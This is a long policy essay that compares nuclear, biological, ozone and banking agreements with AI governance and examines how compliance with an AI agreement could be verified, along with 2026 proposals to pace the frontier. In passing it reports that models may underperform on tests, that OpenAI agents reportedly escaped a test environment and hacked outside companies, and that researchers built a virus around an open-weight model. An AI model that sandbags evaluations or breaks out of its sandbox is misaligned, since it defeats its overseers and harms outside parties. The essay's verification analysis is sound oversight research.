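The verdicts below are judgements, and a leaked memo or a minister's memoir could change several of them.

| Change | Weaker rule? | Reason given | Best other explanation | Race to the bottom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US revocation, January 2025 | Yes | American leadership; no rival's rules mentioned | A campaign promise | Undecided, leaning against |
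| US order against state laws, December 2025 | It attacks rules but cannot repeal them | A race with adversaries | Industry lobbying; dislike of regulation | Undecided, leaning towards |
| EU Digital Omnibus, July 2026 | Delayed, with some new bans | Competitiveness and late standards | Late standards | Undecided |
| Britain's missing bill | No rule existed | International principles should come first | A belief that one country's law would achieve little | Undecided; at most regulatory chill |
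| California, New York and Illinois laws | No, stricter | Not applicable | Not applicable | Does not fit |
| South Korea's act | No, stricter but lenient | Not applicable | Not applicable | Does not fit |
| China's chatbot rules, 2023 | Stricter than before, softer than the draft | Balancing development and security | Ordinary consultation | Undecided |
| Missing Seoul frameworks | A promise not kept | Usually none | Low priority for companies far from the frontier | Mostly does not fit |
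| OpenAI's conditional clause, 2025 | It permits loosening | Rivals without comparable safeguards | A wish for flexibility | Fits as a plan |
| Anthropic's dropped promise, 2026 | Yes | Competitors pressing ahead | Dangerous abilities are hard to measure | Fits |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No, it adds promises | Companies should police themselves | Not applicable | Does not fit as a loosening |

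Companies made the changes that best fit the pattern of loosening rules to compete, and those changes are part of a safety race. None of the governments' changes is a clear case of regulatory competition. A company can rewrite its safety policy in weeks and has little reason to hide that it is watching its rivals. Coalitions, campaign promises or lobbyists could also have led a government to loosen its rules, so a race between governments would be hard to recognise even if one were under way.

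## Earlier agreements on dangerous or cross-border technology

Governments dealt with rivals and holdouts long before AI. In 1946 they failed to agree on international control of atomic energy, but every country in the United Nations eventually joined the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer.

### The Baruch Plan: no agreement at all

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some of its officials seriously considered giving them up. A State Department committee, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone could not control atomic energy. It proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The authority would have spread its plants among several countries so that no state would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International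 Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. His version let no state veto the punishment of a violator and began with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs until later. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining chips, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies. The plan required them to disclose both before the Americans decided whether to proceed.

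The Soviet Union replied five days later with nearly the reverse, and each plan required the other side to give something up first. Under the Soviet plan, countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months and punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would stay.

In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The plan was "a dead letter by early 1947", according to the Department of Energy's *International control*. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 it and the United States together had more than 10,000 warheads.

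A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Many American officials expected the United States to keep its atomic monopoly for years, partly because they believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Two government science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that any inspection scheme could have given Washington enough information without seeming to Moscow to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

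### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a bargain with a few holdouts

The next big attempt was to stop nuclear weapons from spreading rather than to abolish them at once. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material.

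Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA), members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The treaty also bars members from supplying nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can check the material. Under its minimum participation clause, the treaty could take effect only after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states ratified it.

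India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons. The three armed states could join only by disarming, as South Africa did in 1991, according to NTI's *NPT tutorial*. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, decided to sell only to countries that accepted checks on all their nuclear activities, which cut off all three.

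The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its supply ban in 2008 because the United States wanted to trade with it. Such a ban lasts only as long as the suppliers value it more than the outsider's business or friendship. Squassoni (2008), in *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps*, notes that the decision referred to India's promises, including a halt to nuclear testing, but did not say that trade would stop if India tested again. After 16 years outside, India got much of what members get and kept its nuclear weapons.

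Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have caught some cheating and missed some. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member in good standing, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA then drew up an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The treaty also lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

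Iran is now testing the system. It has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, and says the damage makes safe access impossible. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) predicts that the Council will take no action, because Russia and China opposed the resolution and both have vetoes. A similar report in 2006 led to sanctions. By November Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

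President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 of a world with 25 or more nuclear powers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. There are now nine, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit. But Kennedy was giving a warning rather than a careful forecast, and American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan a reason not to build a bomb.

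The disarmament half of the bargain has fared much worse. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that 12,187 warheads remain, and it expects the total to start rising. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. In May, the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

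### The Biological Weapons Convention: nearly everyone joined, and a founder cheated

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. Nearly 190 states have joined. Israel is one of the few that never signed, and the convention imposes no penalty on states that stay out.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official custodians, greatly expanded its weapons programme after signing. It hid much of the work in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned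 the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because it saw little military use for them. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme, later wrote that his colleagues never believed the Americans had stopped. The United States had no way to prove that it had, so giving up the weapons did not reassure the Soviet Union.

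Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose drug companies' secrets, since the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. Inspections of AI laboratories could raise much the same concern about secrets.

### The Montreal Protocol: penalties, payments and no holdouts left

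The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and members later agreed to phase them out. It could take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so countries that hardly used CFCs could not bring it into force by themselves.

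Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. Later they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and refuse products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Countries that stayed out therefore lost customers and suppliers in member countries. Non-members that could show they were keeping the limits were exempt, so a country could avoid the restrictions without joining.

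China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. They had done little to cause the damage, and hundreds of millions of their people had no refrigerator. Poorer members already had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the rich members created a fund to cover the added cost of switching to chemicals that did less harm to ozone. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members and the fund came close together, so it is hard to say which persuaded them. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

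Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances, and a committee of members reviews the figures. The committee usually offers help before punishment. When Russia could not meet its 1996 phase-out deadline, other members helped pay for the transition while restricting its exports of these substances. Atmospheric measurements provide an independent check. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell.

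Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals covered, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. But this was an unusually favourable case. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, the American firm DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. American officials calculated that their country would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone. The United States therefore had good reason to act whatever other states did, so the trade measures probably mattered more for the states that joined late than for the United States.

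### Bank rules: two big markets and then everyone else

By the 1980s regulators worried that international banks held too little capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. But a country that raised its capital requirement alone would handicap its own banks, especially against Japanese ones, which held very little.

In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard for bank capital and implicitly threatened to apply it to any foreign bank operating in New York or London. No large bank could afford to leave both. Japan agreed within the year, after winning a concession that let its banks count part of the paper gains on their shareholdings as capital. In 1988 twelve countries' regulators adopted the Basel Accord, which required international banks to hold capital worth 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. The accord was not a treaty, and national regulators supervised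 their own banks without international inspectors. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted the rules in some form.

The bank capital rules spread widely but worked much less well. Banks moved risky assets to places where the rules did not count them, and several banks that met the minimum capital requirement still needed rescuing in 2008. Much of the capital covered by Japan's concession vanished when share prices collapsed in the 1990s.

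Airlines face similar pressure. If the United States judges that a country's aviation regulator does not meet international safety standards, airlines from that country can't add U.S. routes. It downgraded Mexico's rating in 2021, and Mexico regained the top rating in 2023 after changing its aviation law.

### What the agreements have in common

| Agreement | What it limited | Who stayed out | How members treated outsiders | How they checked compliance | What happened |
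|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All military uses of atomic energy | The Soviet Union | Never settled | Proposed international ownership and inspections | No agreement, then an arms race |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons | India, Pakistan, Israel; North Korea left | A ban on nuclear trade from 1992, lifted for India | IAEA inspections | Nine nuclear powers, and little recent disarmament |
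| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | A few states, including Israel | No penalty in the treaty | No inspections | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemicals that destroy ozone | At first China, India and others; now nobody | Trade bans, and money for poorer states that joined | National reports and air measurements | Nearly complete phase-out |
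| Basel Accord, 1988 | Banks operating with too little capital | Most countries at first | Pressure through access to New York and London | National regulators | Wide adoption, but banks found ways around it |

In the agreements where holdouts became few or harmless, members controlled something that outsiders needed. Members of the CFC agreement controlled trade and money, and members of the banking agreement controlled two financial centres. Nuclear suppliers had similar power over countries that wanted reactors, but much less over a country that wanted a bomb badly enough to go without what they supplied.

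The countries that started the successful agreements also wanted the limit for themselves. The United States expected to gain from protecting the ozone layer whatever other countries did, and American banks wanted their Japanese rivals to bear the same cost. In 1946, no leading power wanted atomic control on terms its rival could accept. The successful agreements also included concessions to reluctant states, though the one to Japan shows that a concession can undermine the rule it wins support for.

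The number of states outside a treaty is a poor measure of its success when the banned weapon can be made in secret. Nearly every state joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but its worst known violator, the Soviet Union, was a founding member.

### A smaller measure between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union also took steps that limited nothing. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following year the two governments set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. (It was a teleprinter, in spite of the popular image of a red telephone.)

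The United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, when President Lyndon Johnson explained that American aircraft were heading towards a ship that Israel had attacked, not towards the fighting. The hotline may have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding, but both countries kept building missiles. The planned US–China channel for AI incidents could be useful in the same limited way, if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

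### How well the comparisons fit AI

AI's commercial value makes limits more expensive than they were for most of these technologies. In 1946 no company or hospital depended on nuclear power, which had not yet been developed. Millions of homes had refrigerators that used CFCs, but the replacement chemicals cooled food just as well. Developers have no safe substitute for the most capable AI model. An agreement could exempt ordinary AI products and restrict only frontier models, but companies expect their largest profits from frontier models.

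Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. The ozone and banking cases suggest that private development need not prevent an agreement. Companies that bear a cost at home want their rivals to bear it too, as California's carmakers did. DuPont could also expect to make money from complying with the ozone limits. An AI developer might earn something from safety services, but probably not enough to replace the revenue lost by holding back its best model.

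Rapid change is a more serious problem. The NPT can rely on controls on uranium and plutonium because bombs still need one or the other. Bank rules, by contrast, cover products that can change faster than the rules do. The Montreal Protocol addresses this by letting a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, which binds every member without a new round of ratifications. An AI agreement could use the same method to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve. However, the United States and China would each be nervous about letting a majority change limits on their own companies.

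A finished model is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Once someone has published or stolen its weights, no trade ban can undo the copying. Biological weapons are the closest match, since anyone with the skill can grow a large stock from a small sample. Controls on AI would therefore have to work mainly before a model is released, by controlling training and securing the weights.

The best reason to compare AI with nuclear technology is that only a few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, which puts those companies in a position like that of the nuclear suppliers. But the United States already lets China buy second-tier chips, and China is building its own chip industry. The nuclear suppliers' exemption for India suggests that an export ban can weaken for political reasons long before the countries it targets can do without the product.

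### The argument over nuclear comparisons

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the Baruch Plan is worth studying because it is a rare case in which influential people in the leading state seriously considered giving up a monopoly on a powerful technology. They show that radical proposals can become official policy when people think a new technology is dangerous enough. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, also draws on nuclear history to argue that arms control for military AI is possible and that communities of experts can help bring it about.

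*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues that the lessons of the Baruch Plan and later American–Soviet arms talks should shape AI agreements. It calls the loss of sovereignty in arms control "largely symbolic". That is hard to reconcile with the 1946 plan, under which inspectors would have learned what Soviet laboratories could do and how much uranium the country had. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay by the blogger Signore Galilei, draws nearly the opposite lesson, that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than giving one body a monopoly.

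Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which armies use in countless ways, rather than to a weapon. If he is right, a treaty covering all AI would make little sense, just as a treaty covering all engines would. His objection is convincing for AI in general but weaker against a limit on a small number of extremely capable models, which a government could define by the compute used to train them.

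Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between nuclear weapons and AI. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what an atomic bomb does, while the worst accidents feared from AI remain theoretical. Nuclear tests and missiles are also easier to observe from outside. They add that extra bombs have little strategic value once a country can certainly retaliate after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which a further lead stops being useful. This last difference may be the most important, because the low value of extra bombs helped the superpowers accept limits on their missiles in the 1970s, and neither the United States nor China has a comparable reason to feel that it has enough AI.

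In 2021, they thought relations between the great powers were much less zero-sum than in 1946, which made cooperation look more hopeful. That gap is probably narrower after several years of export controls and tariff disputes, though the American and Chinese economies are still far more connected than the American and Soviet economies ever were.

### The agreements nobody tried to make

Historians mostly study agreements that governments signed or at least negotiated. Suppose a hundred technologies alarm people over a century, governments attempt treaties on twenty, and ten of the treaties work. A study of the twenty would find a 50% success rate, although only ten of the hundred technologies were effectively controlled. There are few negotiating records for the other eighty, because officials judged an agreement hopeless or never considered one.

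The bias can also make cooperation look harder than it is, if cases that did not need a treaty are counted as failures. Some of the eighty may have turned out to be harmless, and states may have held back from others without a treaty because the weapon was not worth having.

Governments also choose which treaties to join. Many members of the NPT never wanted a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty could restrain a state that wanted one. South Africa's decision to disarm is stronger evidence, although changes in its politics and security also gave it reasons to do so. The ozone agreement has a related problem, since it became famous partly because the conditions for success were so good.

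Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They therefore focus more on how officials formed their beliefs and reacted to events than on the plan's final failure. On that reading, American overconfidence about Soviet uranium is a better guide to AI than the December 1946 vote, because a government today could misjudge a rival's chips or algorithms in the same way.

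## Whether compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

In 1946, American officials had no good way to find out how much uranium the Soviet Union had. Officials today can identify a rival's large data centres in satellite images, but the images don't show what the chips inside are computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, warns that countries might refuse to regulate their own companies unless they can see that rivals are doing the same.

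Verification can be far from perfect and still change a state's decision. Suppose that in the two-state race, a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good. A state then does better to pause only if it thinks its rival is more than about 81% likely to pause, so a state that puts the chance at 60% will race. Now add inspections that catch 70% of cheats and never accuse an honest rival. By the state's estimate, 60 of 100 rivals would be honest and pass, and inspectors would catch 28 of the 40 cheats and miss 12. A rival that passes is therefore honest in 60 cases out of 72, or 83%, which is just enough for the state to pause. If inspectors caught only half the cheats, the figure would be 75% and the state would still race.

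The example leaves out false alarms and delays in detection. False alarms could wreck an agreement that both sides were keeping, and a rival that hides its newest model for long enough can build a lead that nobody can undo.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the subject. It assesses which agreements states could check now and which they could check after five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for instance that developers can spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

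| What states agree to do | Checkable today | Checkable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or transfer chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

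A limit on frontier models belongs in the fourth row. The understanding on military AI that Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting belongs in the last row, so Trump and Xi may have chosen one of the hardest promises to check.

### Data centres and their power supply

A state can use satellites and intelligence to look for big data centres without anyone's permission. Epoch AI, a research group outside government, does something similar. It estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) that the largest one in operation, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If a research group can produce such a ranking, intelligence agencies can presumably produce a better one.

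The most powerful sites are also few and unevenly spread. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same energy. An agreement that measured sites in megawatts would therefore overstate the computing capacity of Chinese ones.

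This kind of checking reveals little, because a rival can already see the buildings. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities next to secret military equipment, so that inspectors could visit later without seeing too much.

Inspectors can't tell from power use whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. They also couldn't enforce a low limit this way, because a run that broke it could draw too little power to stand out. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each working at a typical 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about a month while drawing a megawatt or two.

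### Who owns the chips

Few companies can make advanced chips, so a register could start at the factory and record each buyer, and inspectors could make spot checks. Harack and colleagues list wider tracking of chips and chipmaking machines among the first things governments could do together.

A chip can also help prove where it is. It answers a signal from a server at a known place, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer means the chip is nearby. In optical fibre, an answer within 10 milliseconds puts it less than about 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia had built optional software of this kind by December 2025, according to Reuters. The Chip Security bill, as introduced in the US Congress that year, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. However, a chip's location doesn't show who owns it, and neither location nor ownership shows who is renting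 it from abroad.

A register would miss the chips already sold, but their share of all computing power would shrink quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, 2026). If that continued, a register of new chips would cover roughly half of all the computing power ever sold after nine months, and three-quarters after eighteen. The remaining 25% would still be a lot of computing power. Harack and colleagues also point out that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised ones.

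The register would show each side how much the other's armed forces were buying. China would also have to disclose how many chips Huawei makes, and Washington would learn from that how well its export controls were working.

### The size of a training run

To check a limit on training, inspectors must learn something about the computation without copying it. Harack and colleagues propose using cryptographic commitments for this. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file, but if anyone changes the file, the string no longer matches.

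Suppose China has to show that a data centre stayed under a limit. While the chips run, trusted hardware produces cryptographic commitments to the code, the training data and the model. China later takes the files to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments, run the agreed checks and release only the result. American officials learn whether the run stayed within the limit without obtaining the model.

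There are two ways to produce the commitments. One is to use confidential computing, a feature some leading chips already have, which processes data without exposing it and can certify what ran. The other is to put separate verification devices in the data centre's network and record commitments for all the traffic. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install, because they can use older and simpler chips that both sides can examine. They also say that many questions about the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale remain open.

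Adding new monitoring features to AI chips seems a much less promising way to check compliance. Nvidia and Huawei might have to cooperate, and replacing enough of the world's chips would take years. An inspector also can't confirm the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a Chinese official who suspected a hidden American function in an Nvidia chip would have no good way to rule it out.

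No country has built the neutral data centre, which is the part of the scheme that most needs political agreement. Each state would send its most valuable files to a building that the other helped to construct. The scheme also covers only the sites that a state has declared. Opening a data centre proves what happened there, but the state could have others that it hasn't declared, so cooperative checks would still need support from satellites and spies.

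The estimate, made in July 2025, is for five years of serious effort rather than five calendar years. The field is young. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces it to a paper written a month before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020.

### The tests a model passed

An agreement would serve its purpose better by limiting dangerous abilities than by limiting computing, because a small training run can produce a dangerous model and a large one can produce a harmless model. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board in which verification covers how developers trained a model, what it can do, and whether they tested it properly.

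The neutral data centre could host these tests too. Commitments would show that the model tested was the one the developer later released, which an ordinary test report can't do. The inspecting state could also keep its questions secret, so a developer couldn't train a model to pass the test. That protects both American and Chinese secrets, since a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon is sensitive.

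Secret tests create a new suspicion, however, because the country under inspection can't easily tell whether a test measures what the other side says it does or something else. Harack and colleagues suggest "meta-evaluations", which are checks on the tests themselves, but don't expect these checks to be perfect.

A more basic problem is that a model may perform below its real ability in tests, or a developer may train it to. Even in the joint tests between friendly governments, results varied with the attempts and the graders. Cryptography can prove that a model passed a test, but it can't make the test more reliable.

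### Research inside a company

The most intrusive check is to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of evaluators, such as METR's, lasting, employee-like access. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, and report incidents. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

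Human inspection is the quickest method to start because it needs no new hardware. But Harack and colleagues think human inspectors are too unreliable, and too great a security risk, to be the only check on an agreement. Inspectors see the research ideas that let one company train a better model than another with the same chips. These ideas are probably the hardest secrets to protect, because an inspector can remember them after leaving.

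An arrangement that works between Anthropic and an American nonprofit might not work with a Chinese official involved. The American and Chinese governments could each send evaluators to companies in their own countries, such as Anthropic and DeepSeek, but then each government would have to trust the other's reports.

Evaluators would also have to make difficult judgements about the purpose of research. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. During the wait it may still use the model for safety and security work, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter, in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). An experiment that makes a model more reliable could count as safety work or as capability research, and evaluators might not be able to tell from a company's description whether it had classified the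 experiment honestly.

### Why computing power will reveal less over time

Harack and colleagues build their scheme around chips because chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. That advantage is shrinking. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

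Those figures are for using models rather than training them. Training is also getting more efficient, so models trained below a fixed threshold would become more capable each year. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but then they would have to inspect more and smaller data centres, including many that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Harack and colleagues note that exempting weaker hardware makes an agreement much easier to carry out but leaves a significant proportion of AI work outside it, at least initially.

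Models with downloadable weights make compliance harder to check, because inspectors who watched the training run can't watch everyone who later runs the model. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype computer virus that researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built around a downloadable model from 2025. The virus runs on a single chip in a computer it has already infected, so no company could notice the misuse and cut off access.

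Controls on computing are still useful. The first model with a new ability usually still needs an enormous data centre, and the best downloadable models are some months behind the leading ones. By monitoring the largest sites, governments could learn when a new danger is about to appear and have some time to prepare. Monitoring would do much less to stop the danger from spreading afterwards.

### The requests for better tools

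On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and their number later passed 1,300. They wrote that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means.

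The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI endorsed it in similar terms, saying AI development may one day speed up so much that the world will need to pace it. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

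The letter also left "pace" undefined. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a certain capability level. This definition is sensible, but capability is much harder to check than the number of chips. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, without waiting for governments, and to let third parties verify it.

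Amodei went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he set out five principles for a law on frontier developers, while still rejecting a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
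- Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside every frontier company.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, several times Anthropic's own wait.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

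These are proposals for American law, so they wouldn't let China check anything, but they could still provide some of what an agreement needs. If evaluators had worked inside American companies for several years, US negotiators would know what evaluators can find out and which secrets they learn in the process.

### The objections

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), accusing established companies of wanting rules that new competitors can't afford. O'Callahan, who signed the July letter, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that the signatories he knows are sincere. They may well be, but a sincere proposal can still protect the companies that make it.

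The contents of Amodei's plan are a better answer to the charge of regulatory capture. The plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas and that obeying the law shouldn't shield a company from being sued. Companies trying to capture a regulator usually want the opposite. Still, a challenger that caught up with the leaders would face heavy costs just as it began to threaten them.

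Karpf (2026) raises a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that a company winning the race shouldn't set its pace. Amodei largely agrees about self-regulation and wants a law because, he wrote, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

Verification is also intrusive. Developers worry about exposing their research, and armed forces will not want rivals anywhere near their computers. The proposed technical solution is a neutral data centre designed to reveal only whether someone broke a rule. This is a good answer for developers worried about their model weights, but it is less convincing to armed forces, which have to assume that the other side's best hackers will attack the centre. Harack and colleagues list resistance to extremely sophisticated cyberattacks among the research still to be finished.

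Washington's strongest objection is probably that honest countries would slow down while cheats caught up. Amodei would combine domestic regulation with tighter controls on chips, on Chinese access to foreign data centres and on distillation. He also argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. Parekh reports that Amodei estimates American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A wait of two or three months would be a noticeable part of that lead, though companies could keep using their older models for research in the meantime.

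This reply protects the United States if it slows down without an agreement, but it may make an agreement harder to reach. China would have to open its data centres to inspectors from a country that was trying to stop it getting chips for them, and it could reasonably suspect the inspectors of gathering information for the next round of export controls.
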